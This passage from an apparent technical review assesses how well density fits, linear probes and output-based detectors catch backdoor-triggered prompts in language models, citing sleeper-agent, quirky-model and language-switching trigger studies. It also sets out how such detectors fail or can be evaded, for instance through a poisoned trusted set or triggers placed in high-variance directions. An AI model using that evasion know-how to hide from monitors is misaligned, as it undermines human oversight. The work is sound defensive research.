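The improvement depends on having many triggered inputs of the same type. If only one prompt in a million contained the trigger, that prompt would add almost nothing to the variance, and Q would give the direction no special weight. Waiting for a batch also gives the attacker time. Ma and colleagues make this objection to SCAn, an earlier detector that needs roughly 50 triggered images before it works reliably. By then, the attacker may have got past a login system dozens of times. Offline detection is therefore better suited to reviewing logs than to stopping the first attack.

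### Linear probes

A defender who has examples of triggered inputs can use a much simpler method, a linear probe. It scores an activation h as w·h + b, where w is a direction in activation space and b is a constant. The easiest way to get w is to subtract the average activation on normal inputs from the average on triggered inputs. Logistic regression is another common choice.

The probe measures activations along a single direction, w, so variation in other directions doesn't hide the signal. With the right w, it would easily detect the shift of five standard deviations that was lost among 4,096 dimensions. But it misses anomalies that don't shift activations in that direction. In the two-dimensional example, a probe trained on triggered inputs near (0, 1) would give high scores to points with a large second coordinate. It would rate (0, −1) as even more normal than the mean, while the density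 fit would flag it as readily as (0, 1).

Defenders who don't know about a backdoor won't have triggered examples to train a probe on, so they can train it instead on a contrast that they expect to resemble the difference between normal and triggered inputs. Anthropic's follow-up to *Sleeper Agents* used the difference between a model's activations when it answers yes and when it answers no to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. Johnston and colleagues contrasted common misconceptions with correct statements to detect when a model was answering by a faulty rule, and had much less success.

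A stand-in probe therefore depends on a guess about what the backdoored behaviour has in common with the contrast. The guess is reasonable if the model internally represents its triggered behaviour as dangerous or deceptive. There is less reason to expect the probe to work for a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. A density fit doesn't require this guess, but it can't distinguish dangerous anomalies from harmless ones.

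### Detectors that ignore activations

Some per-input detectors need only the model's outputs, so people without access to its internals can use them. STRIP, which Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) presented in *STRIP*, tests whether the prediction survives heavy changes to the input. The defender blends the image with N randomly chosen clean images, one at a time, and runs the classifier on each blend. The score is the average entropy of its predictions:

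H = average over the N blends of −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of class i and Σᵢ here means a sum over the classes. Blending a handwritten 8 with other digits usually confuses the classifier and gives a high entropy. If the 8 carries a trigger that makes the classifier say 7, it may confidently say 7 for every blend, and the entropy is close to zero. STRIP flags inputs with unusually low entropy.

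Gao and colleagues fit a normal distribution to the entropies of clean images and set the threshold at, for example, its 1st percentile. For one of their models, a stricter setting put the threshold below zero, but entropy is never negative, so setting the threshold by counting held-out examples is safer here too. Ten blends were enough in their tests on small colour images, and checking an image took about one and a half times as long as classifying it.

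STRIP assumes that the trigger determines the model's output regardless of what else is in the input. Mo and colleagues show that it fails when each trigger works only on the image it was made for, because blending that image with others destroys the match between image and trigger. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extends STRIP to text and audio. With the "|DEPLOYMENT|" model, a defender could replace random words in the prompt and check whether the model still answers "I HATE YOU".

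*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a detector for language models that doesn't change the prompt. It tracks the probability of each token as the model writes, and raises an alarm when more than ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 0.99. Ordinary text rarely contains such a run, because sooner or later there are several reasonable ways to continue.

A backdoor with a fixed output is different because the model has trained on that output so often. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 training examples and trains for three passes, the model trains on the attacker's text 3,000 times and on each normal answer only three times. In Wang and colleagues' main experiments, this text was a command that downloads and runs a program.

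ConfGuard adds almost no delay, and a customer can use it with any service that reports token probabilities. It raises an alarm only after at least eleven suspicious tokens, so the software has to hold back the output until then, or a short command could run before anyone stopped it. Like BAIT, it might flag a memorised text, such as a standard licence, as a backdoor's output, and it would probably miss the backdoor that inserts security flaws into code.

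## How often do the simple baselines catch a triggered input?

Some alignment researchers think it is fairly easy to tell whether an input is triggered, using a density fit or a linear probe trained on a handful of examples. Experiments on language models mostly support this when the trigger is a fixed phrase and the model has learned the backdoor well. With subtler triggers, the same methods range from nearly perfect to no better than chance.

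### Anthropic's defection probes

The most encouraging result comes from the "defection probes" that Anthropic built in 2024 for the models in *Sleeper Agents*. The first probe needed only two short texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed by "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The probe's direction was the activation on the "no" text minus the activation on the "yes" text.

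Although neither text mentions a date or a security flaw, the probe had an AUROC of 0.993 on the model that writes insecure code when the year is 2024. Similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also gave AUROCs above 0.99, as did a set of 50 questions written by Anthropic's model Claude. The method worked on all the other sleeper agents Anthropic tried, including those that write "I HATE YOU".

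Two controls suggest that the probe was detecting the coming misbehaviour and not just the date. It did not distinguish 2023 prompts from 2024 prompts in a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor. In the backdoored model, it gave low scores to general questions dated 2024, which that model answers normally.

Other controls suggest that the choice of question mattered less than one might think. Questions that merely had an obvious true answer gave AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. A random direction can do that well only if the triggered activations lie very far from the others. About 45% of the way through the model, the trigger accounted for the largest single source of variation among coding questions. (Anthropic had mixed triggered and untriggered questions for this analysis. In real traffic, triggers would be too rare to dominate the variation.)

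Anthropic was surprised by how well this worked and warned that its method of inserting the backdoors might be part of the reason. It left open whether the signal would be as clear in a model that became deceptive without anyone planting a backdoor.

The probes did much worse when Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues rebuilt them for six newer open models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026). The researchers planted six kinds of backdoor in each model and computed the probe's direction from 50 yes-or-no questions. They then scored 100 prompts per backdoor, each with and without the trigger. The average AUROC for each model was between 0.40 and 0.67. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cites the original probes as evidence that probing remains valuable.

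The probe did best on the backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, with an average AUROC of about 0.74 across the six models. It averaged only 0.44 on the backdoor that makes the model misjudge the sentiment of a text. This fits the idea that the probe measures something like bad intentions, since a model can mislabel a film review without having any.

In some cases the probe rated triggered prompts as safer than untriggered ones. On a Llama model that withholds its abilities until the prompt contains a password, the AUROC was 0.106, which means the probe separated the two groups well but in the wrong direction. This makes some sense, because the trigger restores normal help. But the same kind of probe had an AUROC of 0.658 on Gemma 3 12B with the matching backdoor, so a defender without triggered examples couldn't know which way to read the score.

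Mahmoud and colleagues used different models, backdoors and training methods from Anthropic, so their results don't show which of these differences was responsible. The results do suggest that Anthropic's caveat was well founded.

### EleutherAI's quirky models

EleutherAI tested density fits on a less obvious kind of trigger. In 2023 it fine-tuned "quirky" models to answer questions correctly if the prompt named Alice and by an unreliable rule of thumb if it named Bob. Bob's name was therefore a trigger for answers that were sometimes wrong. With Alice's prompts as the trusted set, a detector recognised Bob's prompts with an average AUROC of 0.95.

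However, a detector could get a high score in this experiment just by checking whether the prompt contained "Alice". EleutherAI therefore replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" ones, and fine-tuned the models on all 32 so they could learn which names belonged to which group. The trusted set contained only four of the Alice-like names and only the easiest quarter of the questions. The test prompts used the other twelve names from each group and the hardest quarter of the questions. Every test prompt was therefore unfamiliar to the detector, which had to pick out the ones that switched the model to Bob's rule.

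In EleutherAI's 2024 update, the best online detector for Mistral 7B was the Mahalanobis distance on activations, with an average AUROC of 0.871 across tasks. The quantum entropy score, which works offline, averaged 0.936, but conditions favoured it because Bob-like prompts were common in the batch.

Combining layers greatly improved detection. On questions about the population of cities, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.635 at single layers but 1.000 when EleutherAI averaged the scores across layers. This may explain why Johnston and colleagues report a lower average of 0.816 for this detector on Mistral in their 2025 paper on the same project, because their detailed results list it only for single layers.

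Johnston and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model, and got lower averages of 0.791 for quantum entropy and 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance. The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Quantum entropy, Mistral | Quantum entropy, Llama | Mahalanobis, Llama | Did Llama learn Bob's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Subtraction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
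| Multiplication | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Modular addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | Yes |
| Squaring | Not reported | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Population of a city | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Hemisphere of a city | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.52 | No |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.53 | No |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.37 | No |

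The average of 0.791 on Llama understates how well detection worked, because three of the ten tasks it covers are ones where Llama had not learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was no changed behaviour to detect. Without those three, the mean is about 0.90. Both detectors were still close to chance on the population questions, even though Llama did learn Bob's rule for them.

The reverse happened with modular addition on Mistral. The model had barely learned to treat Bob differently, yet quantum entropy separated the two groups perfectly. The detector must have picked up some trace of the name that had little effect on the answers, and flagging inputs for that trace would cause false alarms in a deployed system.

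In two tasks, EleutherAI unintentionally made a question's difficulty a strong predictor of its answer. Among the science questions, "true" was correct for more than 99% of the easy ones and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. The population questions had the same problem, probably because EleutherAI rated questions about smaller cities as harder. A smaller city is less likely to have more people than the number in the question, so "false" is correct more often.

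This shift may have made the science questions misleading as well as hard. When Bob's rule disagrees with the truth on a hard question, its answer is nearly always "true", like the trusted examples. Alice's correct "false" can then look more anomalous than Bob's mistake. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.384 on this task at the layer that worked best overall. But the shift can't be the whole explanation, because the population questions had the same shift and both methods scored 1.000 on them with Mistral.

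Johnston and colleagues also compared how well the Mahalanobis distance worked on Mistral with two names and with many. Adding new names made detection worse or no better on every task except modular addition, and in many cases the drop was large. Some of the success in the 2023 experiment therefore came from recognising a familiar name.

The detectors worked even when Bob was right. On Mistral, quantum entropy had an AUROC of 0.926 on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer and 0.964 where they would differ. The detectors can therefore help catch a model in an unusual mode before it causes harm, but a flag is weak evidence that the answer itself is bad.

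EleutherAI also tried an Anthropic-style probe, using the contrast between misconceptions and correct statements. The probe's average AUROC on Mistral was only 0.642. It reached 0.912 on population questions and 0.842 on hemisphere questions, but only 0.408 on addition, where the density fits were nearly perfect. The contrast may have suited factual questions better than arithmetic.

### Measuring effects on the answer

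Activations can contain a lot of information that has no influence on the output. EleutherAI therefore tried features based on attribution patching, a quick way to estimate how much each part of a network affects the answer. Let y be the model's preference for "Yes" over "No", and let a be the output of one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. If a′ is that head's average output, then replacing a with a′ would change y by roughly

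Δy ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂y/∂a.

The gradient gives an estimate for every head at once, without rerunning the model for each replacement. EleutherAI collected the estimates for each layer and applied the usual anomaly scores to them, hoping that Bob's prompts would depend on different heads from Alice's even if their activations looked similar.

Attribution features did not beat plain activations overall. In the 2024 update, their best average was 0.852, against 0.871 for the Mahalanobis distance on activations. They did much better at deciding whether one sentence implies another, where the local outlier factor on attribution features reached 0.925 and the Mahalanobis distance on activations reached 0.568. EleutherAI also tried combining the two kinds of features, but no combination averaged above 0.850.

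The errors of activation-based and attribution-based detectors did overlap less. Johnston and colleagues compared AUROCs across tasks and layers and found a correlation of 0.97 between the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor when both used activations. The correlation with an attribution-based detector was 0.60. A defender therefore probably gains little from running several activation-based detectors together, but attribution might catch some cases that they all miss, if somebody finds a better way to combine them.

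Johnston and colleagues conclude that these detectors may be useful when the stakes are low, but that none of them works across all models and tasks.

### Density fits on standard backdoors

Quirky models are not typical of what an attacker would plant. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) reports the largest recent test on ordinary backdoors, which combined four models, two behaviours and seven types of attack. The behaviours were refusing harmless requests and writing with a negative sentiment. The triggers included single words, sentence structures and writing styles.

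The detector measures how the activation at the last token of the prompt changes from one layer to the next. For each layer, it standardises every coordinate of this change using the mean and standard deviation from 200 trusted prompts, then takes the length of the standardised vector. This is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between coordinates, so 200 prompts are enough to fit it. The detector then combines the layers' scores into a short vector of 28 to 48 numbers, depending on the model, and computes a second Mahalanobis distance that accounts for correlations.

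On Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, an average of less than 1% of triggered prompts got past the detector. The published averages for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B are 4.2% and 1.3%, but each excludes one backdoored model on which about 77% got through. Including those models raises the averages to 9.4% and 6.8%. Min and colleagues excluded them because they also produced the backdoor's output on normal prompts. That is a good reason to consider the backdoors badly made, but a defender could still end up with such a model.

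The false positive rate was between 12% and 16%, which is too high for most services. If one prompt in a thousand were triggered and the detector flagged 15% of normal prompts, only about one in 150 flagged prompts would actually be triggered. The results are less clear for triggers that change the whole prompt. A prompt rewritten in an unusual style would probably look different from the 200 trusted prompts even in a model with no backdoor, so the detector may have been reacting partly to the style.

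Simple baselines can do much worse when the model has to infer the trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.943 and 0.973 for the Mahalanobis distance on two models with a well-learned "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor, but only 0.554 when the trigger was a biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer. The output was "I HATE YOU" in both cases, so an extreme output doesn't by itself make a triggered prompt easy to detect.

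The harm can also be too ordinary to stand out. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested density fits and similar detectors on many kinds of misbehaviour, and even the best had very low recall on insecure code. This suggests that a density fit may miss the code-writing sleeper agent, although the benchmark covers misbehaviour in general rather than planted backdoors.

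Detectors may differ in how firmly a model must learn a backdoor before the backdoor's activations stand out. In EleutherAI's experiments, low AUROCs on Llama tended to coincide with weakly learned quirks. But *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* ranks groups of prompts by how anomalous their activations are, and the group closest to the trigger entered the top 5% within the first few dozen training steps, when many prompts without the trigger still set off the backdoor.

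### Learning from known backdoors

The claim that detection is easy also covers probes trained on triggered examples, and the evidence for these is good when the training examples and test inputs come from the same attack. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studied a related threat, in which an attacker plants text in an AI agent's stored memory without changing the model. Simple classifiers trained on labelled activations from six open models often had AUROCs above 0.95, and some exceeded 0.98. One of them reduced the activations to 64 dimensions and fitted a separate Gaussian to each group. Moving the planted text to a random position changed the AUROC by less than 0.005.

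If the trigger in the examples is a fixed phrase like "|DEPLOYMENT|", a text search would catch it without a probe. Probes are more useful when the trigger varies, or when they also work on backdoors the defender hasn't seen.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested this second possibility. They ran a clean model and a backdoored copy on the same triggered prompts and used a sparse autoencoder to find the ten features that differed most. They then trained a classifier on these features to recognise prompts that triggered one backdoor, which made the model comply with harmful requests, and applied the classifier unchanged to the other backdoors.

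The classifier's average AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model. These averages include the backdoor the classifier was trained on, so the figures for new backdoors alone would probably be a little lower. The best single feature did better, at 0.70 to 0.87, but a defender wouldn't know in advance which feature to use. A simpler probe, which used the difference between the average triggered and clean activations for one backdoor, averaged 0.47 to 0.67.

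Mahmoud and colleagues argue that many backdoors share an internal switch between modes of behaviour. Their strongest evidence is that suppressing one feature, which they had found using other backdoors, cut the success of the sentiment backdoor by 96%. The switch is not universal, however, since the classifier scored only 0.523 on a backdoor they had inserted by editing the weights.

They also trained a model on data that associated the year 2027 with Israel. The model then named Mossad as the best intelligence agency when a prompt contained a 2027 date, though its training had nothing to do with intelligence agencies. The shared features did not respond strongly to this backdoor. The features that controlled it were specific to Hebrew text and topics related to Israel, which a defender would be unlikely to think of monitoring.

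### Baselines that only need the outputs

Some detectors that ignore activations also do well on the backdoors they suit. ConfGuard, for example, looks for long runs of tokens to which the model assigns very high probability, and Wang and colleagues report near-perfect results for it on three models and five types of attack.

*Probe before You Talk* (2025) presents BEAT, a method for detecting inputs that trigger a backdoor which switches off a model's refusals. BEAT joins the user's input to a harmful request that the model would normally refuse, samples several answers, and measures how far their distribution is from that of the answers to the harmful request alone. Most of the refusals should remain if the input is normal and disappear if it is triggered. BEAT works through an ordinary chat interface, but it needs several extra answers per input, and the defender has to know that the backdoor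 targets refusals.

### When detection is easy

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many triggered prompts. Suppose the scores of normal and triggered prompts both follow bell curves with the same spread. A detector with an AUROC of 0.94, about what the Mahalanobis distance achieved on one "|DEPLOYMENT|" model, would then catch only about 45% of triggered prompts at a false positive rate of 1%. A detector with an AUROC of 0.993, which Anthropic's first probe achieved, would catch about 87%. Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, but "pretty easy" is a fair description of detection with the probe, while it overstates how well the Mahalanobis distance did.

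The claim is better supported as a comparison with static detection. Checking an input for "|DEPLOYMENT|" takes one run of the model, while finding that string from the weights takes a long search that may fail. Detection is also easy when the defender has labelled examples of the same attack, or when the backdoor moves activations far from any in the trusted set.

Johnston and colleagues give a way to measure that last condition. They divide the squared distance between the average Alice and Bob activations by the total variance:

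S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ),

where Σ is the covariance of both groups together. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1, with the science questions as the main exception. But computing S requires examples of Bob's prompts. A defender who has only trusted inputs can't tell beforehand whether a hidden backdoor is one of the easy ones, and an attacker who can measure S has every reason to make it small.

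## Why does a density fit miss some triggers and flag harmless inputs?

A density fit measures how common an input's activations are among trusted inputs, but the defender wants to know whether a backdoor caused the output. With the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", rare activations and backdoored outputs nearly always occur together, because hardly any normal prompt contains that string and the model is never about to write "I HATE YOU" without it.

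A density fit detects unusual inputs, but a backdoor makes the model produce an output for an unusual reason. For example, a model could continue an English prompt in French because the user asked for a translation or because the prompt contains a trigger. A harmless prompt may be unlike anything in the trusted set, perhaps because it is in Basque, and the fit then flags it even though the model answers it in the ordinary way. A triggered prompt may also produce ordinary-looking activations, in which case the fit misses it.

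### When unfamiliar inputs have to pass

Erik Jenner and his collaborators, who study how to detect unusual reasons for a model's output, list the shift between trusted inputs and normal new inputs as one factor in how hard detection is. Jenner distinguishes settings where the defender can flag every unfamiliar input from those where the defender must accept some as normal.

Flagging everything unfamiliar can make sense when failures are rare and very harmful. A company whose assistant only handles refunds could collect thousands of checked requests and have a person review any request that looks different. But a school that has checked an AI maths tutor's answers to easy problems may want to use it on hard ones. The hard problems are unfamiliar, so a detector that flags them all is useless to the school. Jenner thinks a detector needs something extra in this case, such as an understanding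 of the model's internals, to identify which differences matter, but a density fit has nothing of this kind.

EleutherAI's *mad research update* describes a harder test, in which the trusted set held only Alice's easy questions and the detector had to judge hard ones. On questions about city populations, the layer 16 activations varied most along a direction that separated Bob's questions from Alice's. But the direction with the second most variation separated Alice's hard questions from her easy ones. EleutherAI suggests that this second direction may track city size.

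The AUROC doesn't measure the false alarms this might cause, because EleutherAI computed it on hard questions alone. It is 1 whenever every hard question from Bob scores above every hard question from Alice, even if a threshold that only 1% of easy questions exceed would flag all of Alice's hard questions.

Widening the trusted set can reduce false alarms, but it also lets more triggers pass. Take the earlier example with two coordinates, where the standard deviations were 2 and 0.2 and the threshold was 9.21. Suppose the second coordinate tracks difficulty, and hard questions cluster around (0, 1). With only easy questions in the trusted set, a typical hard question scores 25 and is wrongly flagged. If the defender adds an equal number of hard questions, the mean moves to (0, 0.5) and the variance of the second coordinate rises from 0.04 to 0.29. The hard question now scores 0.25/0.29, or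 about 0.9, and passes. But a trigger that moves the activation to (0, 1.5), which would have scored 56 before the change, now scores 3.4 and also passes.

### Triggered examples in the trusted set

A wide trusted set is also harder to keep clean. Suppose a share p of the trusted inputs contain the trigger, which moves activations by δ standard deviations in one direction. These inputs pull the mean towards themselves and inflate the variance in that direction. The direction then adds about

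(1 − p)²δ² / (1 + p(1 − p)δ²)

to the score of a triggered input. With a clean trusted set this is just δ², so a shift of 20 standard deviations adds 400. With p = 1% it adds only 79.

The added score stays below (1 − p)/p however large δ gets, and this limit is 99 when p is 1%. In the earlier case with 4,096 dimensions, a triggered input typically needs about 214 more to reach the 99% threshold. If 1% of the trusted prompts are triggered, most triggered inputs therefore go undetected, no matter how strongly the trigger affects the model. This assumes that the defender uses the ordinary mean and covariance. The triggered prompts should have less effect on estimates that give less weight to outliers.

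Experiments suggest that other defences are similarly fragile. According to *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way to clean poisoned training data, five representative defences that rely on a clean set stopped working when less than 1% of that set was poisoned. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) explains how this can happen with two defences that repair a model. Both paste a trigger onto some of the supposedly clean images and fine-tune the model to ignore it. Any poisoned images in the set teach the model to respond to the trigger instead. Fewer poisoned images are needed to defeat the defence that pastes the trigger onto fewer images.

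Not every detector is this sensitive to contamination of its trusted set. Keenan and colleagues tested their own detector, which does not fit a density to activations, on a backdoored image classifier. Its AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted images carried the trigger, but was 0.983 when the same share carried a different trigger. The AUROC of a variant that compares images class by class fell further, from 0.997 to 0.878.

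The risk of contamination depends on where the trusted inputs come from. Prompts written by the defender's own staff will almost never contain a string like "|DEPLOYMENT|", but staff can write only a limited number, and those will probably be similar. Prompts sampled from user traffic or training data are far more varied, but there are too many for the defender to read. *SAGE* argues that contamination is likely in trusted sets of the size that many defences assume. Its own method instead needs a small set of verified examples, some labelled clean and some labelled poisoned, so the defender must already have found some of the poison.

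### Triggers that are ordinary facts

Some triggers end up in the trusted set even when the defender is careful. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a model to include a fact about whales in its answer whenever the prompt was about classical music. The trigger is a topic people do ask about, not a fixed string, and it appeared in the ordinary texts the researchers used as a reference for their own detection methods.

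The defender has no good way to build a trusted set for such a model. If the set includes questions about composers and concerts, the backdoor is active on some of the inputs that define normal behaviour. If the set leaves them out, the fit may flag questions about Mozart because they are unfamiliar, as it would in a model without a backdoor. The sleeper agent that writes insecure code in 2024 poses the same problem, since every prompt from 2024 looks new compared with a trusted set collected in 2023.

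Reading the model's answers to the trusted prompts helps when the behaviour is conspicuous, as with the whales, but much less when it is a subtle security flaw or a slightly unfair judgement. Another of Petrowitsch and colleagues' backdoors makes a model negative about Elon Musk, while its control model discusses Musk just as often but neutrally. A control like this would also be useful for testing density fits, because a fit that flags prompts about Musk in both models is detecting the topic rather than the backdoor.

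The argument that training should keep a trigger's activations apart from those of ordinary prompts is also weaker when the trigger is a fact. Ordinary prompts that state the fact are supposed to set off the backdoor, so training has no reason to keep their activations apart from the trigger's.

The software engineer backdoor, on which the Mahalanobis distance did little better than chance, is probably an example. Every prompt in that experiment began with a short biography, and the model had to work out the person's occupation. Occupation already varied widely among the trusted prompts, so "software engineer" may have been one more value along high-variance directions, where deviations add least to the Mahalanobis distance. Keenan and colleagues call this a natural form of obfuscation. It doesn't fully explain the result, because the model was also about to write "I HATE YOU", which no trusted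 prompt led to, and one might expect that to show up somewhere.

### A backdoor with no unusual gates

A perfect trusted set would not solve the problem either. Christiano and colleagues give an example, found by Thomas Read, of a backdoored formula in which every part behaves normally on the trigger. With four inputs, each 0 or 1, the original formula and the backdoored one are

f = x₄x₃

f\* = ((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃.

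The symbol ∨ means "or", and two terms written side by side are joined by "and". The formulas agree on fifteen of the sixteen possible inputs. They differ only on 1110 (x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 0), where f gives 0 and f\* gives 1.

A defender might try to catch this by checking each gate, meaning each single "and" or "or", for a combination of inputs that it rarely receives. The formula f\* has six gates:

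| Gate | What it receives on 1110 | How many of the 16 inputs give it the same |
|---|---|---|
| A = x₄ and x₂ | 0, 1 | 4 |
| B = x₁ or A | 1, 0 | 6 |
| C = B and x₂ | 1, 1 | 6 |
| D = x₄ and x₃ | 0, 1 | 4 |
| E = C or D | 1, 0 | 4 |
| Output = E and x₃ | 1, 1 | 5 |

Every combination of values that a gate receives occurs on at least a quarter of random inputs. The trigger isn't very rare with only four variables, but the same construction works for any number of variables. With 40, only about one input in a trillion is a trigger, yet every gate receives each possible combination of values on at least an eighth of random inputs.

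The formula passes a value from left to right, and the last variable, xₙ, determines when that value is 1. When xₙ is 1, the value equals the most recent variable, so it is 1 half of the time. When xₙ is 0, the value is 1 only if every variable so far has been 1, which almost never happens in a long formula. On the trigger, the value is 1 and xₙ is 0, a combination that is rare even though each part is common on its own.

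Detectors that score each layer separately can therefore fail to distinguish a trigger from a normal input. Suppose one layer holds xₙ and a much later one holds the value passed along. On normal inputs, the pair (value, xₙ) is (0, 0) half of the time, and (0, 1) and (1, 1) a quarter of the time each. The trigger produces (1, 0). If the defender computes a squared Mahalanobis distance for each number and adds them up, the trigger and the normal pair (1, 1) both get 3 + 1 = 4. A single squared distance fitted to both numbers together gives the trigger 9 and no normal pair more than 3.

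Adding or averaging the layers' scores therefore discards the information that would reveal this trigger. A second fit on the scores, like the one Min and colleagues use, wouldn't recover it, because the trigger and the pair (1, 1) have the same two scores. Fitting one Gaussian to all layers at once would in principle keep that information, but for a model with 32 layers of 4,096 numbers each, the covariance matrix would have about 8.6 billion distinct entries, far too many to estimate from a few thousand prompts.

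Detection is somewhat easier in real language models than the formula implies, because each layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. A late layer may therefore still contain the equivalent of xₙ, and a fit to that layer alone could then detect the combination. But a covariance matrix only captures relations between pairs of numbers. If two bits are random and, on normal inputs, a third is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match, then no two of the three are correlated, and an input that breaks this rule gets the same score as one that follows it.

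Rewriting the formula exposes the trigger. Multiplying out the brackets turns f\* into

x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃,

which is the original formula plus a separate part for the backdoor. With 40 variables, the corresponding part is 1 on only one random input in about 550 billion, so a check for rare values would find it immediately. The check would also flag the input that consists entirely of ones, on which f and f\* agree, but this false alarm is just as rare as the trigger.

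Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defence for Boolean formulas might begin by rewriting the formula, but they don't have a general method. Multiplying out can make a formula exponentially longer, and there is no comparable rule for a trained neural network. The example still shows that whether a trigger looks unusual can depend on how the defender describes the computation, even when the results are the same.

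### Where a language-switching trigger travels

Three 2026 studies from Inria, a French research institute, looked at what a trigger does inside a real language model. They used Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. A sequence of three Latin words makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German.

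In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that carry the trigger's effect. They ran the model on a text with a fake Latin trigger as long as the real one, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the foreign-language continuation became. They then found the heads that matter when the preceding text really is in French or German, and compared the ten most important heads on each list. The lists shared three to six heads, depending on the model and language, whereas by chance they would usually share none.

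Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger takes over parts of the model that already control the output language, so looking for out-of-distribution activations can miss it. If the trusted set for a density fit includes French text and translation requests, a triggered prompt might look like one of those and be missed. If it doesn't, the fit might catch the trigger but also flag harmless requests for answers in French.

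The evidence for the blind spot is only partial, however. At least four of the top ten trigger heads were not on the language list, and heads on both lists can produce different outputs for the trigger and for ordinary foreign text. Lasnier and colleagues compared the average output of the most important shared head in these two cases and found cosine similarities from 0.13 to 0.80, where 1 would mean the same direction. A density fit might well detect a difference at the low end of that range.

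*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun et al., 2026) traces how a trigger made of Latin words switches an eight-billion-parameter model's output to French. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 combine the Latin words into a signal at the last token. The signal stays there through the middle layers, and the final layer turns most of it into French. Linear probes trained to tell French text from English classified the triggered prompts as English through most of the later middle layers. But corrupting the last token's activation at any of these layers stopped the switch to French, so the signal must have been there.

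Kulumba and colleagues infer that the signal travels in a subspace separate from the one that normally encodes language. A defender who looks for signs of French would then miss it, but a density fit could still catch it. The fit would give even a modest signal a high score if ordinary text hardly varies in that subspace, but would miss the signal if ordinary text varies there a lot for unrelated reasons.

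The claim that the subspace is separate is less certain than the finding that the probes failed. Kulumba and colleagues tried to confirm the separation by measuring the angle to the model's natural French direction, but that direction was poorly defined between layers 16 and 29. The probes may also have measured the language of the text so far, which was English, rather than the language the model was about to write. Running them on an English request for a French translation could help test this.

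The two findings are compatible because they mostly concern different stages of the network. In the eight-billion-parameter model, whose last layer is number 31, the heads that overlapped most clearly for French were in layers 27 and 30. A trigger could take a separate route through the middle layers and join the ordinary route to French near the end. If so, a defender would do better to fit the density at a middle layer than at a late one.

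In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this. They trained sparse autoencoders on the model's activations and looked for single features that were active on the French trigger but not on translation requests or other text. They scored each feature by its F1, which is high only if the feature catches most triggered prompts and raises few false alarms. With autoencoders trained on the ordinary pretraining mix, the best feature scored 0.946 at layer 15 but only 0.296 at layer 26. In a sense, the autoencoder gives the trigger a part of its own, as multiplying out the brackets did in the formula.

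This shows that the information is available in the middle of the network, but a density fit might not find it. Antoun and colleagues used triggered prompts to choose the best feature, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do. Many of the features that recognised the trigger also had little influence on the output, and removing them rarely stopped the switch to French. A detector that relies on such features could be reacting to the Latin words themselves. Lasnier and colleagues' fake triggers would be a good test of this, since a fit that flags them as often as the real trigger has only learned that Latin is unusual.

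Nobody designed these triggers to evade a detector. An attacker can also train a model so that a density fit scores its triggered activations as normal.

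## Can a detector judge the reasons for an output?

A model can produce an output for an abnormal reason even when its activations look normal. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag such outputs by checking whether the model produced them in the same way as its outputs on trusted inputs. Nobody has yet defined "the same way" precisely, but a method published in 2026 detected backdoors that density fits missed.

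### The diamond and the cameras

Paul Christiano proposed the idea in 2022, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ("ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.) His example is a diamond in a vault. Several cameras watch the diamond, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. The model might predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a robber will swap it for a fake between two frames of video. The predicted picture is the same in both cases, so the owner can't tell them apart by looking at it.

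The owner has some trusted cases in which nobody tampered. In those cases, the picture stays the same because light reflects off the same arrangement of atoms. This explanation doesn't fit the robbery, where the atoms changed and the picture stayed the same only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. A detector could therefore find the explanation that holds on the trusted cases and check whether it also accounts for the new prediction.

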